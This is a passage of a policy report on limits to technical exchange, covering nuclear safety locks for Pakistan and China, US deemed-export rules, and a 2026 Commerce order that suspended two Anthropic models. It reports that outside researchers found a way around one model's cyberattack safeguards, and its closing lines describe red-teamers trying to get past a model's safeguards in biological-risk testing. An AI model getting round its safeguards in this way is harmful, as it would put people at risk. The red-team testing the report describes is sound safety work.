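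The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty gives nuclear status only to countries that tested a bomb before 1967. Pakistan first tested one in 1998, so it legally counts as a country without nuclear weapons. The government's lawyers evidently read the ban as covering locks, though one can argue that a lock doesn't help anybody make a bomb.

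The law was probably not the only obstacle. Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch" that could disable their warheads. The Americans could have disproved this only by revealing how the device worked, so the suspicion would have been hard to overcome even if the law had changed.

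The United States instead spent almost $100 million on training and on equipment such as fences, helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. Pakistan often refused to show where or how it used the equipment, since that could reveal where its weapons were. A former official complained that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

Publication might have avoided some of these difficulties. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) recalls a 1999 article in which a friend argued that the United States should declassify basic information about the locks. Pakistan could then have built its own without worrying about American parts in its weapons, although everyone else could have read the information too.

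### The Chinese laboratories and the Cox Report

China had asked for the locks about twenty years before the question arose for Pakistan. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The treaty was a weaker reason to refuse China than to refuse Pakistan, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so counts as a nuclear-weapon state. American secrecy law was a more serious barrier. In the 1990s the Clinton administration also decided against sharing the locks. According to Sanger and Broad, experts in the administration feared that the locks would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how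 American ones worked.

Hecker visited China's weapons laboratories in 1994 and returned wanting to cooperate with them. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked some safety features built into American ones, and in particular that an accidental blast at a single point in the explosive might set off a nuclear explosion. He proposed starting with basic science, nuclear materials and weapons safety, along with help in converting military work to civilian uses.

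The State Department approved a programme in July 1994 but limited it at first to nonproliferation and keeping track of nuclear materials. Laboratory scientists had to coordinate their contacts through a group from six parts of the government, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Hecker calls the bureaucracy stifling and says the laboratories lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists they had come to know. Officials worried about espionage and about Chinese links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

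One episode in his account lends some support to their caution. In October 1994, in the same week that Chinese weapons scientists hosted his delegation, their organisation carried out a nuclear test without telling him. He cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. Chinese scientists had told the visitors that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. This was also true, since a 1996 test in the same series showed that they could use an explosive less likely to go off by accident.

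The narrower programme still produced joint projects, which began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials.

That same year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October it widened its inquiry to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. Three years earlier, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee's report, classified when it was finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that the laboratory had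 fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged Lee with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but not with passing them to China. The newspaper eventually admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

The laboratory exchange collapsed because of an espionage scandal, without anyone having to show that a screened meeting had leaked anything. Its workshops began only in 1996, so they cannot have been the source of what the informant handed over in 1995. Earlier visits are harder to rule out from the dates alone, and Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for much of that period, is not a neutral judge of them.

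Contacts later revived in other forms. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, which included protection against nuclear terrorism. The American and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there. However, the American nonprofit NTI (2026) reported that it helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

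### Why Russia received more help

The limits on sharing were partly technical. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that more complex safety technology requires closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The locks fit this pattern, since officials could recommend them in public but not explain how to install them.

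Russia was also nearly equal to the United States in weapons design. Vorontsova said early contacts had reassured her laboratory that neither side had a critical advantage. The Americans therefore had less to lose from an accidental disclosure to Russia than to China or Pakistan, whose weapons were less advanced. This makes the Russian case less encouraging for a country that believes it is well ahead in AI.

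Political support mattered at least as much. Ilkaev credited the fast start to approval from both countries' top leaders, which spared the scientists most of the bureaucracy. Congress was paying to secure Russian weapons in the 1990s, but by the end of the decade it was investigating contacts with China. Even careful reviewers could not have protected the Chinese programme, because the dispute was no longer about what the scientists had said to each other.

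RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the locks to suggest that AI talks with China may be safer if they avoid technical matters and cover subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The exchange with Russia suggests a somewhat less restrictive rule. Solvents and shipping containers are technical matters too, and the Americans could share them because neither required explaining how American warheads worked.

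## How deemed-export control decides and how well it has worked

American weapons scientists needed an agreement between governments before they could talk to their Russian counterparts in any depth, but foreign engineers and students work beside Americans every day without one. The main rules on what they may learn from their colleagues are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules under a 2018 statute.

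BIS receives roughly a thousand deemed-export licence applications a year. According to GAO, American universities alone had more than two million foreign students and scholars in 2019. Nearly all of them study and do research without a licence, partly because most technology does not require one and partly because of an exemption for open research that dates from the Cold War.

### What counts as a release

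Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, controlled technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when people exchange it with a foreign person in speech or writing. If an engineer turns her screen so that a Chinese colleague can read controlled source code, she has released it to him. She also releases technology if she explains to him over lunch how to fix a controlled manufacturing process. Giving him a password to controlled files requires the same permission as giving him the files.

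The inspection has to reveal technology, however, which these rules define as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A visitor who walks past a closed machine and learns only that the laboratory owns one has not received any. Many entries on the control list define "use" as all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the item. A student can therefore often run a controlled machine without a licence, although full training on it might require one. For software, the rule covers only source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and not the compiled version that a computer runs.

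### Six questions

An employer or university that wants to know whether it needs a licence works through these questions in order:

1. Do the Export Administration Regulations apply at all? The State Department controls weapons technology under separate and stricter rules, and Restricted Data is the Energy Department's responsibility.
2. Is the information already public, or does it come from fundamental research? If so, nobody needs a licence and the questions end here. A book in a public library counts as published, however specialised it is.
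3. Which entry on the Commerce Control List covers it? Each entry has a five-character code. In 3E001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology, as opposed to hardware or software. Anything without an entry of its own falls into a leftover category called EAR99, which seldom needs a licence.
4. What is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence?
5. Does this technology need a licence for that country? Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. The person's employer and plans for the technology can also create a requirement.
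6. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions cover only friendly countries. One that let civilian users in China receive certain items without a licence ended in June 2020.

The nationality test is easy to apply. A researcher from Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule exempts American permanent residents, refugees and others with protected status. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets out this exemption in an earlier wording. But nationality is a rough guide to what someone will do with information. A Chinese citizen who has spent fifteen years in Texas on temporary visas is treated the same as one who arrived last week, until the longer-term resident receives a green card.

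Finding the right entry can be much harder. Exporters usually classify their own technology, but they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to rule on which entry applies. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average of 201 days for a ruling that year, about five times the 38-day average for a licence. Exporters presumably ask about the difficult cases, which would explain some of the gap.

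BIS has nine days to take a first look at an application and can then refer it to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a more senior one. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the applicant's answers. In fiscal year 2023 the first committee reviewed 614 cases and sent 45 of them to the senior one. BIS handled almost 38,000 applications that year, so open disagreement between departments was rare.

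### One researcher, two projects

Suppose Dr. Lin, a Chinese citizen on an exchange visa, joins a university laboratory in Ohio as a postdoctoral researcher. The laboratory designs analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn radio signals into numbers. Phones and radars both need these chips, so the Commerce Control List covers the fastest ones and the knowledge needed to design them.

Lin's first project has a federal science grant with no limits on publication, and the group plans to publish everything it finds. This makes it fundamental research, which the regulation, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), describes as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers also must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security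 reasons. So Lin can see the drawings, write the simulation code and argue about failed designs at the weekly meeting. Information about the failures also qualifies, even if it never appears in a paper, as long as the group is free to publish it.

The exemption covers the results of the research but not the information used to produce them. If a chip company lends the group its confidential design files, those files are still controlled, and Lin may need a licence to open them.

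A year later the same company offers to pay for a second project on a faster converter. Its contract lets it forbid any publication. The university signs, and the work no longer counts as fundamental research. Now somebody has to find the entry on the control list, which is probably 3E001, and look up China on the chart. Lin needs a licence and no exception helps her. The university must apply, describing her background and exactly what she would see. Until the answer comes, her colleagues have to keep her out of the shared folder and the project meetings. (If the contract had only given the company 60 days to check drafts for its own secrets or to file a patent, the research would still have been exempt.)

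Lin's nationality is the same in both projects, and the chips could be almost identical, so only the contract differs. A reasonable argument for this rule is that refusing to show Lin something the group will publish next spring would achieve very little. But the rule also means that the group could post a design online, where the Chinese military could read it, yet need permission to show it privately to one colleague. The plan to show the H5N1 papers only to selected readers ran into the same problem.

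### Where the exemption came from

In February 1980 Commerce officials warned the organisers of a California conference on computer memory that admitting scientists from the Soviet bloc could require export licences, and the organisers withdrew the invitations. The following year the State Department asked the University of Minnesota to limit what a visiting Chinese scholar, Qi Yulu, could learn about computers, and the university refused. The presidents of five leading research universities complained that officials were applying rules meant for industry to teaching and laboratory work. In August 1982, shortly before an optics conference in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers, and authors withdrew scores of them.

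The National Academy of Sciences had by then asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study the problem. Some panel members held security clearances, and intelligence officials briefed the panel. In its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. Far more came through espionage and legal and illegal purchases.

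The panel wanted most university research to be free of controls and the most sensitive part to be classified. It also described a narrow grey area between them, where the government might keep foreigners off a project or ask to see papers early without classifying the work. Research belonged there only if it met four conditions:

- The field was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- The work had a direct military use, or it concerned production techniques with both military and civilian uses.
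- It would give the Soviet military a significant advantage soon.
- The United States was the only source, or the other countries that had it guarded it equally well.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on September 21, 1985, was simpler and had no grey area. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government was to classify the research. Otherwise it was to impose no restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Classification is cumbersome, so officials had a reason to use it sparingly. They also had to decide early, so that a university could decline a project it knew would be secret.

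The directive is still in force, but a president can replace it, and Commerce can rewrite the matching exemption in its regulations. The phrase about statutes also leaves Congress free to restrict unclassified research.

### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

Congress and the Trump administration have mostly kept the exemption's wording and instead attached conditions to federal funding. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises universities, traces the change to a memorandum that President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term, describing open American research as under threat. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and told agencies to collect more information from the universities they fund.

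The National Science Foundation later restricted awards to people and institutions linked to certain foreign talent recruitment programmes, which pay scientists to bring their expertise to another country. In January 2026 the Defense Department announced tighter security for the fundamental research it supports, and the Education Department opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts.

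Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025 would go further by denying federal money for fundamental research done with various institutions, including any Chinese university that supports China's defence work. An amendment that did not become law would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with listed foreign institutions.

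None of this would make Lin's first project need an export licence, because the exemption would still apply, but it could make the project impossible to fund. The July 2026 policy on life sciences research can already have the same effect on the projects of biologists with Chinese partners.

Supporters of tighter rules have a serious argument. When the directive was written, few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories. Chinese researchers now make up a large part of those laboratories' staff, and the Chinese government deliberately moves civilian research into military use. In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American goods or technology.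 By the chairmen's count, the professor acknowledged Energy Department support on about 58 papers, 31 of them written with that centre. But joint papers are public, so the count shows close contact and does not by itself show that China got anything other readers did not.

### Applications, approvals and delays

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* happens to include worldwide totals for deemed-export applications.

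| Year | Applications worldwide | For Taiwanese nationals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 969 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1,308 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1,207 | 7 |
| 2021 | 924 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1,457 | 6 |

Deemed-export applications made up less than 4 percent of the applications BIS reviewed in 2022. Officials approved 25 of the 26 Taiwanese cases and returned the other without a decision. Taiwan's government is friendly to the United States, so these results are a poor guide to how a Chinese or Iranian applicant would fare. Chinese nationals were the largest group in older Commerce figures, but the headline numbers in recent annual reports combine deemed exports with shipments of goods, so they don't show whether this is still true.

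Across all licence types, BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal year 2023, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. In fiscal year 2022, the government approved 69.9 percent of applications involving China, which took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 days for all applications, according to testimony by the head of BIS that Shepardson reported for Reuters.

A high approval rate could mean that officials are lenient or that applicants choose their cases carefully. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that firms seldom spend time and money on an application they expect to lose. A company that expects to be refused a licence for a Chinese national may give the job to someone else, and no refusal appears in the statistics. The records of biological research review also leave out cases dropped before submission.

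Waiting times have grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. The agency called this expeditious because it was below the 90-day limit, and noted that a government shutdown had slowed reviews for 43 days. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, before the shutdown.

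The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed its members and found more serious problems. Some had applications pending for one to two years, and 56 percent said that comparable ones used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. These companies want faster approvals, so they are not neutral, but the two accounts are compatible because an average based on completed applications leaves out those still pending. Even 62 days is about a sixth of a one-year research post.

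### What the auditors found

The most reassuring evidence comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). Auditors sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved over five years. They checked each for completeness, classification, end user and consultation with other departments, and found that none had been approved against the rules.

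The auditors reported a margin of error of zero because the usual formula gives zero when a sample contains no errors. If this had been a simple random sample, it would still have been consistent, at 90 percent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, or some 500 approvals. The auditors tested whether officials had followed the procedure, but did not check whether the Chinese recipients later misused what they got or whether BIS had wrongly refused anybody.

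Auditors have worried more about universities. GAO interviewed officials at 13 universities for *Export Controls* (2006), and these universities generally relied on the exemption for open research. Some avoided controlled projects because a licence took too long, and others moved such work to associated facilities off campus, where access was easier to control. State and Commerce officials found it suspicious that universities applied for so few licences given how many foreign students they had.

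That could be innocent, because exempt research needs no application. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) objected to the negative tone of GAO's report because GAO had identified no violations. But interviewing administrators is not a very good way to find out whether a professor has shown a student a file the student should not have seen.

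GAO raised the same weakness in later reports. In 2020 it found that official guidance did not address the issues most relevant to universities, and in 2022 it recommended that agencies look for further signs that a university was at risk, to target their limited outreach better. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) describes nine universities that reported their own possible deemed-export violations. Four of the cases involved Iranian nationals, and BIS said that most of the universities had not understood the rules.

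### The case for a narrower rule

The rule came close to becoming much stricter in the mid-2000s. In 2004, Commerce's inspector general recommended that officials consider a person's country of birth and count any one of the six activities in the definition of "use" as use. A student could then have needed a licence just to operate a controlled instrument. Academic scientists warned of enormous disruption. Commerce dropped both ideas in May 2006 and set up an advisory committee of people from industry and universities.

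Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA, led the committee. In December 2007 it concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. Its main reason was that the United States no longer had a monopoly on most of the technology it was trying to control. A foreign engineer whom Americans turned away could often learn the same thing in Germany or Japan, and the United States would lose the engineer. The committee also thought the control list had grown so long that officials spent their time on technology of little military importance.

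The committee proposed protecting fewer technologies, but more effectively. Outside experts would review the list every year and remove whatever no longer warranted control. Companies and universities with good internal security could qualify as "trusted entities" and move their own staff between projects with less paperwork. For the technology that remained on the list, officials would consider more than a person's most recent citizenship, including where they were born, where they had lived and what they had done there.

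The last proposal is the weakest part, at least in practical terms. A fuller picture of someone's life probably predicts her behaviour better than her citizenship does, but it takes longer to assemble and two officials could read it differently. The proposal would also have brought back country of birth, which universities had just fought to keep out. Commerce asked for public comments in 2008 and created another advisory committee on emerging technology, but it kept the existing rule. A 2016 revision confirmed the test of most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

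### Enforcement

Deemed-export cases are a small part of export enforcement. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, but the cases it highlighted concerned items companies had sent abroad. The largest penalty in 2025 was $95 million, against Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design tools to listed parties in China.

Penalties for improper releases inside the United States have usually been smaller. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 for giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology. The company had not cut off his access after it realised he needed a licence.

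The best-known conviction came under the State Department's weapons rules. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling drones in flight. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with technical data from the project, and he took some of the material to China. Roth argued that the research was too preliminary for the rules to apply. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received four years in prison.

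*Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists Boeing's $51 million penalty among recent warnings to employers. That penalty also concerned defence data that reached foreign persons. Under the Commerce rules, the maximum civil fine starts at roughly $374,000 per violation, and a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison. A professor who reads about Roth will probably not distinguish closely between the two departments' rules.

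It is hard to infer much from so few cases. Investigators can trace a shipment through customs records and bank transfers, but a conversation at a whiteboard leaves no such records. Most of the known university cases came to light because the university reported itself.

### The exemption for advanced chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls to keep China from buying or making advanced computer chips. The rule included an exception letting American companies share the technology and source code it covered with Chinese employees in the United States without a new licence. Sending the same material to China without permission was still illegal.

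BIS and the departments that reviewed the rule had considered the risk of leaks and concluded that the country would lose less through them than American companies would lose by being unable to employ Chinese engineers. When BIS asked for comments a year later, most commenters agreed, warning that a licence requirement would force out experienced staff and disrupt long projects. The commenters had an obvious interest in avoiding the requirement, but the United States also has an interest in keeping the engineers if they would otherwise work for a competitor in China.

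The inspector general objected that BIS had no plan for the risk it had accepted, though he did not dispute the decision itself. Officials relied on companies to restrict access to sensitive files, vet employees and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Senior officials admitted that BIS had no programme for checking whether any of these measures worked. BIS at first declined to draw up a plan, but in August 2024 it agreed with the recommendation to act and promised more outreach to the companies concerned.

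### Leaks that did not happen

Nobody knows how many leaks the deemed-export rule has prevented. If BIS denied deemed-export applications at the 2 percent rate for all licences, it would have turned down about 30 in 2022. To work out what those refusals achieved, an investigator would need to know how many of the 30 people would have passed the technology on, whether they learned it elsewhere anyway, and whether it would have helped the recipient. The people who received licences are no use as a comparison group, since officials approved them partly because they seemed less risky. Successful leaks are also secret. GAO quoted an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive American technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost".

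Defenders of the rule reply that counting refusals misses its main effect, which is that thousands of workplaces that never receive a refusal lock folders and separate project teams. A licence usually limits what the employee may see, and the employer must enforce those limits. Companies that sponsor many kinds of skilled foreign workers must also state on the visa petition whether the job requires an export licence, so someone has to review the technology before the worker arrives. Penalties give companies a reason to honour what they sign.

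There is some evidence for this. Universities moved controlled research off campus without BIS denying them anything. But companies also lock folders to protect trade secrets from American competitors, and BIS relied on that motive when it exempted Chinese chip engineers from licensing. If companies guard their most valuable technology well without a licence requirement, the requirement explains less of the security at other firms. An inspection programme could at least show whether the rule changes how carefully firms control access, by comparing those that need licences with exempt chip companies.

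## Deemed-export control applied to AI models and safety testing

For most of its history, the deemed-export rule affected AI mainly through the chips that run it. Since 2025, the Commerce Department has twice extended export control to AI models themselves. In January 2025, it published a detailed rule on model weights but dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026, it sent one company a letter, and the company switched off its two newest models worldwide.

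### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The new entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single computer calculations). Officials treated the amount of computing used in training as a reasonable proxy for what a model could do. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, so it covered no existing model.

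The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send such weights anywhere, with a broad exception for companies based in the United States or in 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Those companies could have received weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside China, Russia and about twenty other places. For companies based anywhere else, BIS would have presumed refusal. The framework also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

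The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, as export rules usually do for public information, because a licence requirement can do little about a file that anyone can download. For the same reason, it also exempted closed models that had used less training than it would take to match the best open one. Each strong open release could therefore have raised the threshold for closed models. If a company privately trained an open model further, the result was controlled only if the extra training exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

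As with open research, a laboratory could have posted its weights publicly without a licence but would have needed one to send them privately to a safety institute in Beijing.

The rule's deemed-export requirement did not apply to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 friendly places. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence, much as Chinese chip engineers could under the 2022 rules. But the exemption apparently did not cover contractors and visiting researchers, who are the people most likely to take part in an exchange between laboratories.

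This control would have restricted only a fairly small part of AI safety exchange. It did not cover papers, incident reports or software for running tests. It would mainly have stopped a Chinese institute from examining the weights of a leading American model, which no American laboratory seemed likely to allow anyway.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework because it "stifled American innovation". It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that officials had not specified its form or timing. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the old rule as under a non-enforcement policy.

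### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

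At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This one was far broader. As quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence before Anthropic exported or released either model to any country or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

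Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers, including Americans. The problem arose because the letter controlled use of the models, and Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. The 2025 rule would not have caused this problem, because it controlled weights, which few people ever handle.

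The order also interrupted safety work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while the institute was evaluating the two models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that even a control on weights alone could bar some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the weakness. Unlike the 2025 rule, the letter had no exemption for permanent employees.

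The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a minor problem. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the order kept very little from China. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and concerns only the one technique in the report. Officials may also have worried about what else people would find.

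On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained under export control, although it had the stronger safeguards. The difference makes sense if officials mainly wanted to know who was using the technology, since they can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

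Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

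### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick justified the order by writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited lets BIS require a licence when the risk of such use is unacceptable, and it names the countries. His order was broader and applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a German hospital. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented. The government could reply that a narrower ban would have been easy to evade because Anthropic had no way to tell a Chinese officer from a Canadian lawyer.

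Lutnick's other legal basis was a power in the 2018 export control statute to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

A more basic question is whether someone who uses a model receives an export at all. The deemed-export rule requires a release of technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

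Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares a model's answers to compiled software. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why the rule should cover a model's answers on the ground that a rival can use them to copy the model, as the government might argue. This kind of copying, called distillation, involves asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers.

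Rozenshtein describes a better theory for the government. If a model explained how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, the explanation itself could count as technology under the regulations, and the user would certainly have received it. This might justify blocking particular answers. To justify blocking the whole model, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

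The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The BIS opinions are stronger evidence, because legislators also write bills to settle unclear points of law.

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether models still on sale had the same abilities.

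Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licences (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letter, but this doesn't fully answer the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

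Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Officials therefore got what they wanted from Anthropic without having to prove that they had the power to demand it.

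### What changed after June

The order now works mainly as a warning. An executive order of June 2 had set up a process in which developers may voluntarily show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this process. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the framework for the process, but it declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the administration, called the process voluntary in name only.

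*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said they were. He claimed that Anthropic had come under export control within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. The threat of using export-control law may matter more than the law itself, as with the Atomic Energy Act after the *Progressive* case.

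Access for foreign testers has also remained uneven. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic launched the model on September 1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although similar American organisations had been given access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only that month, after long negotiations, and still could not use Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

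It is unclear whether the June order caused any of this. The controls had ended by then, and the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Still, a company that had to withdraw two models because foreigners could use them has an obvious reason to be careful about giving them early access to its next model.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls encourage other countries to buy or develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment. Some European lawmakers were already calling American power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

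### Testing models for biological risk

Existing export rules can also obstruct safety work even without a special letter and when all the scientists come from friendly countries. The clearest example is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask the model specialist questions, set it tasks with many steps and try to get past its safeguards. They then record its answers so that the developer can fix any problems.

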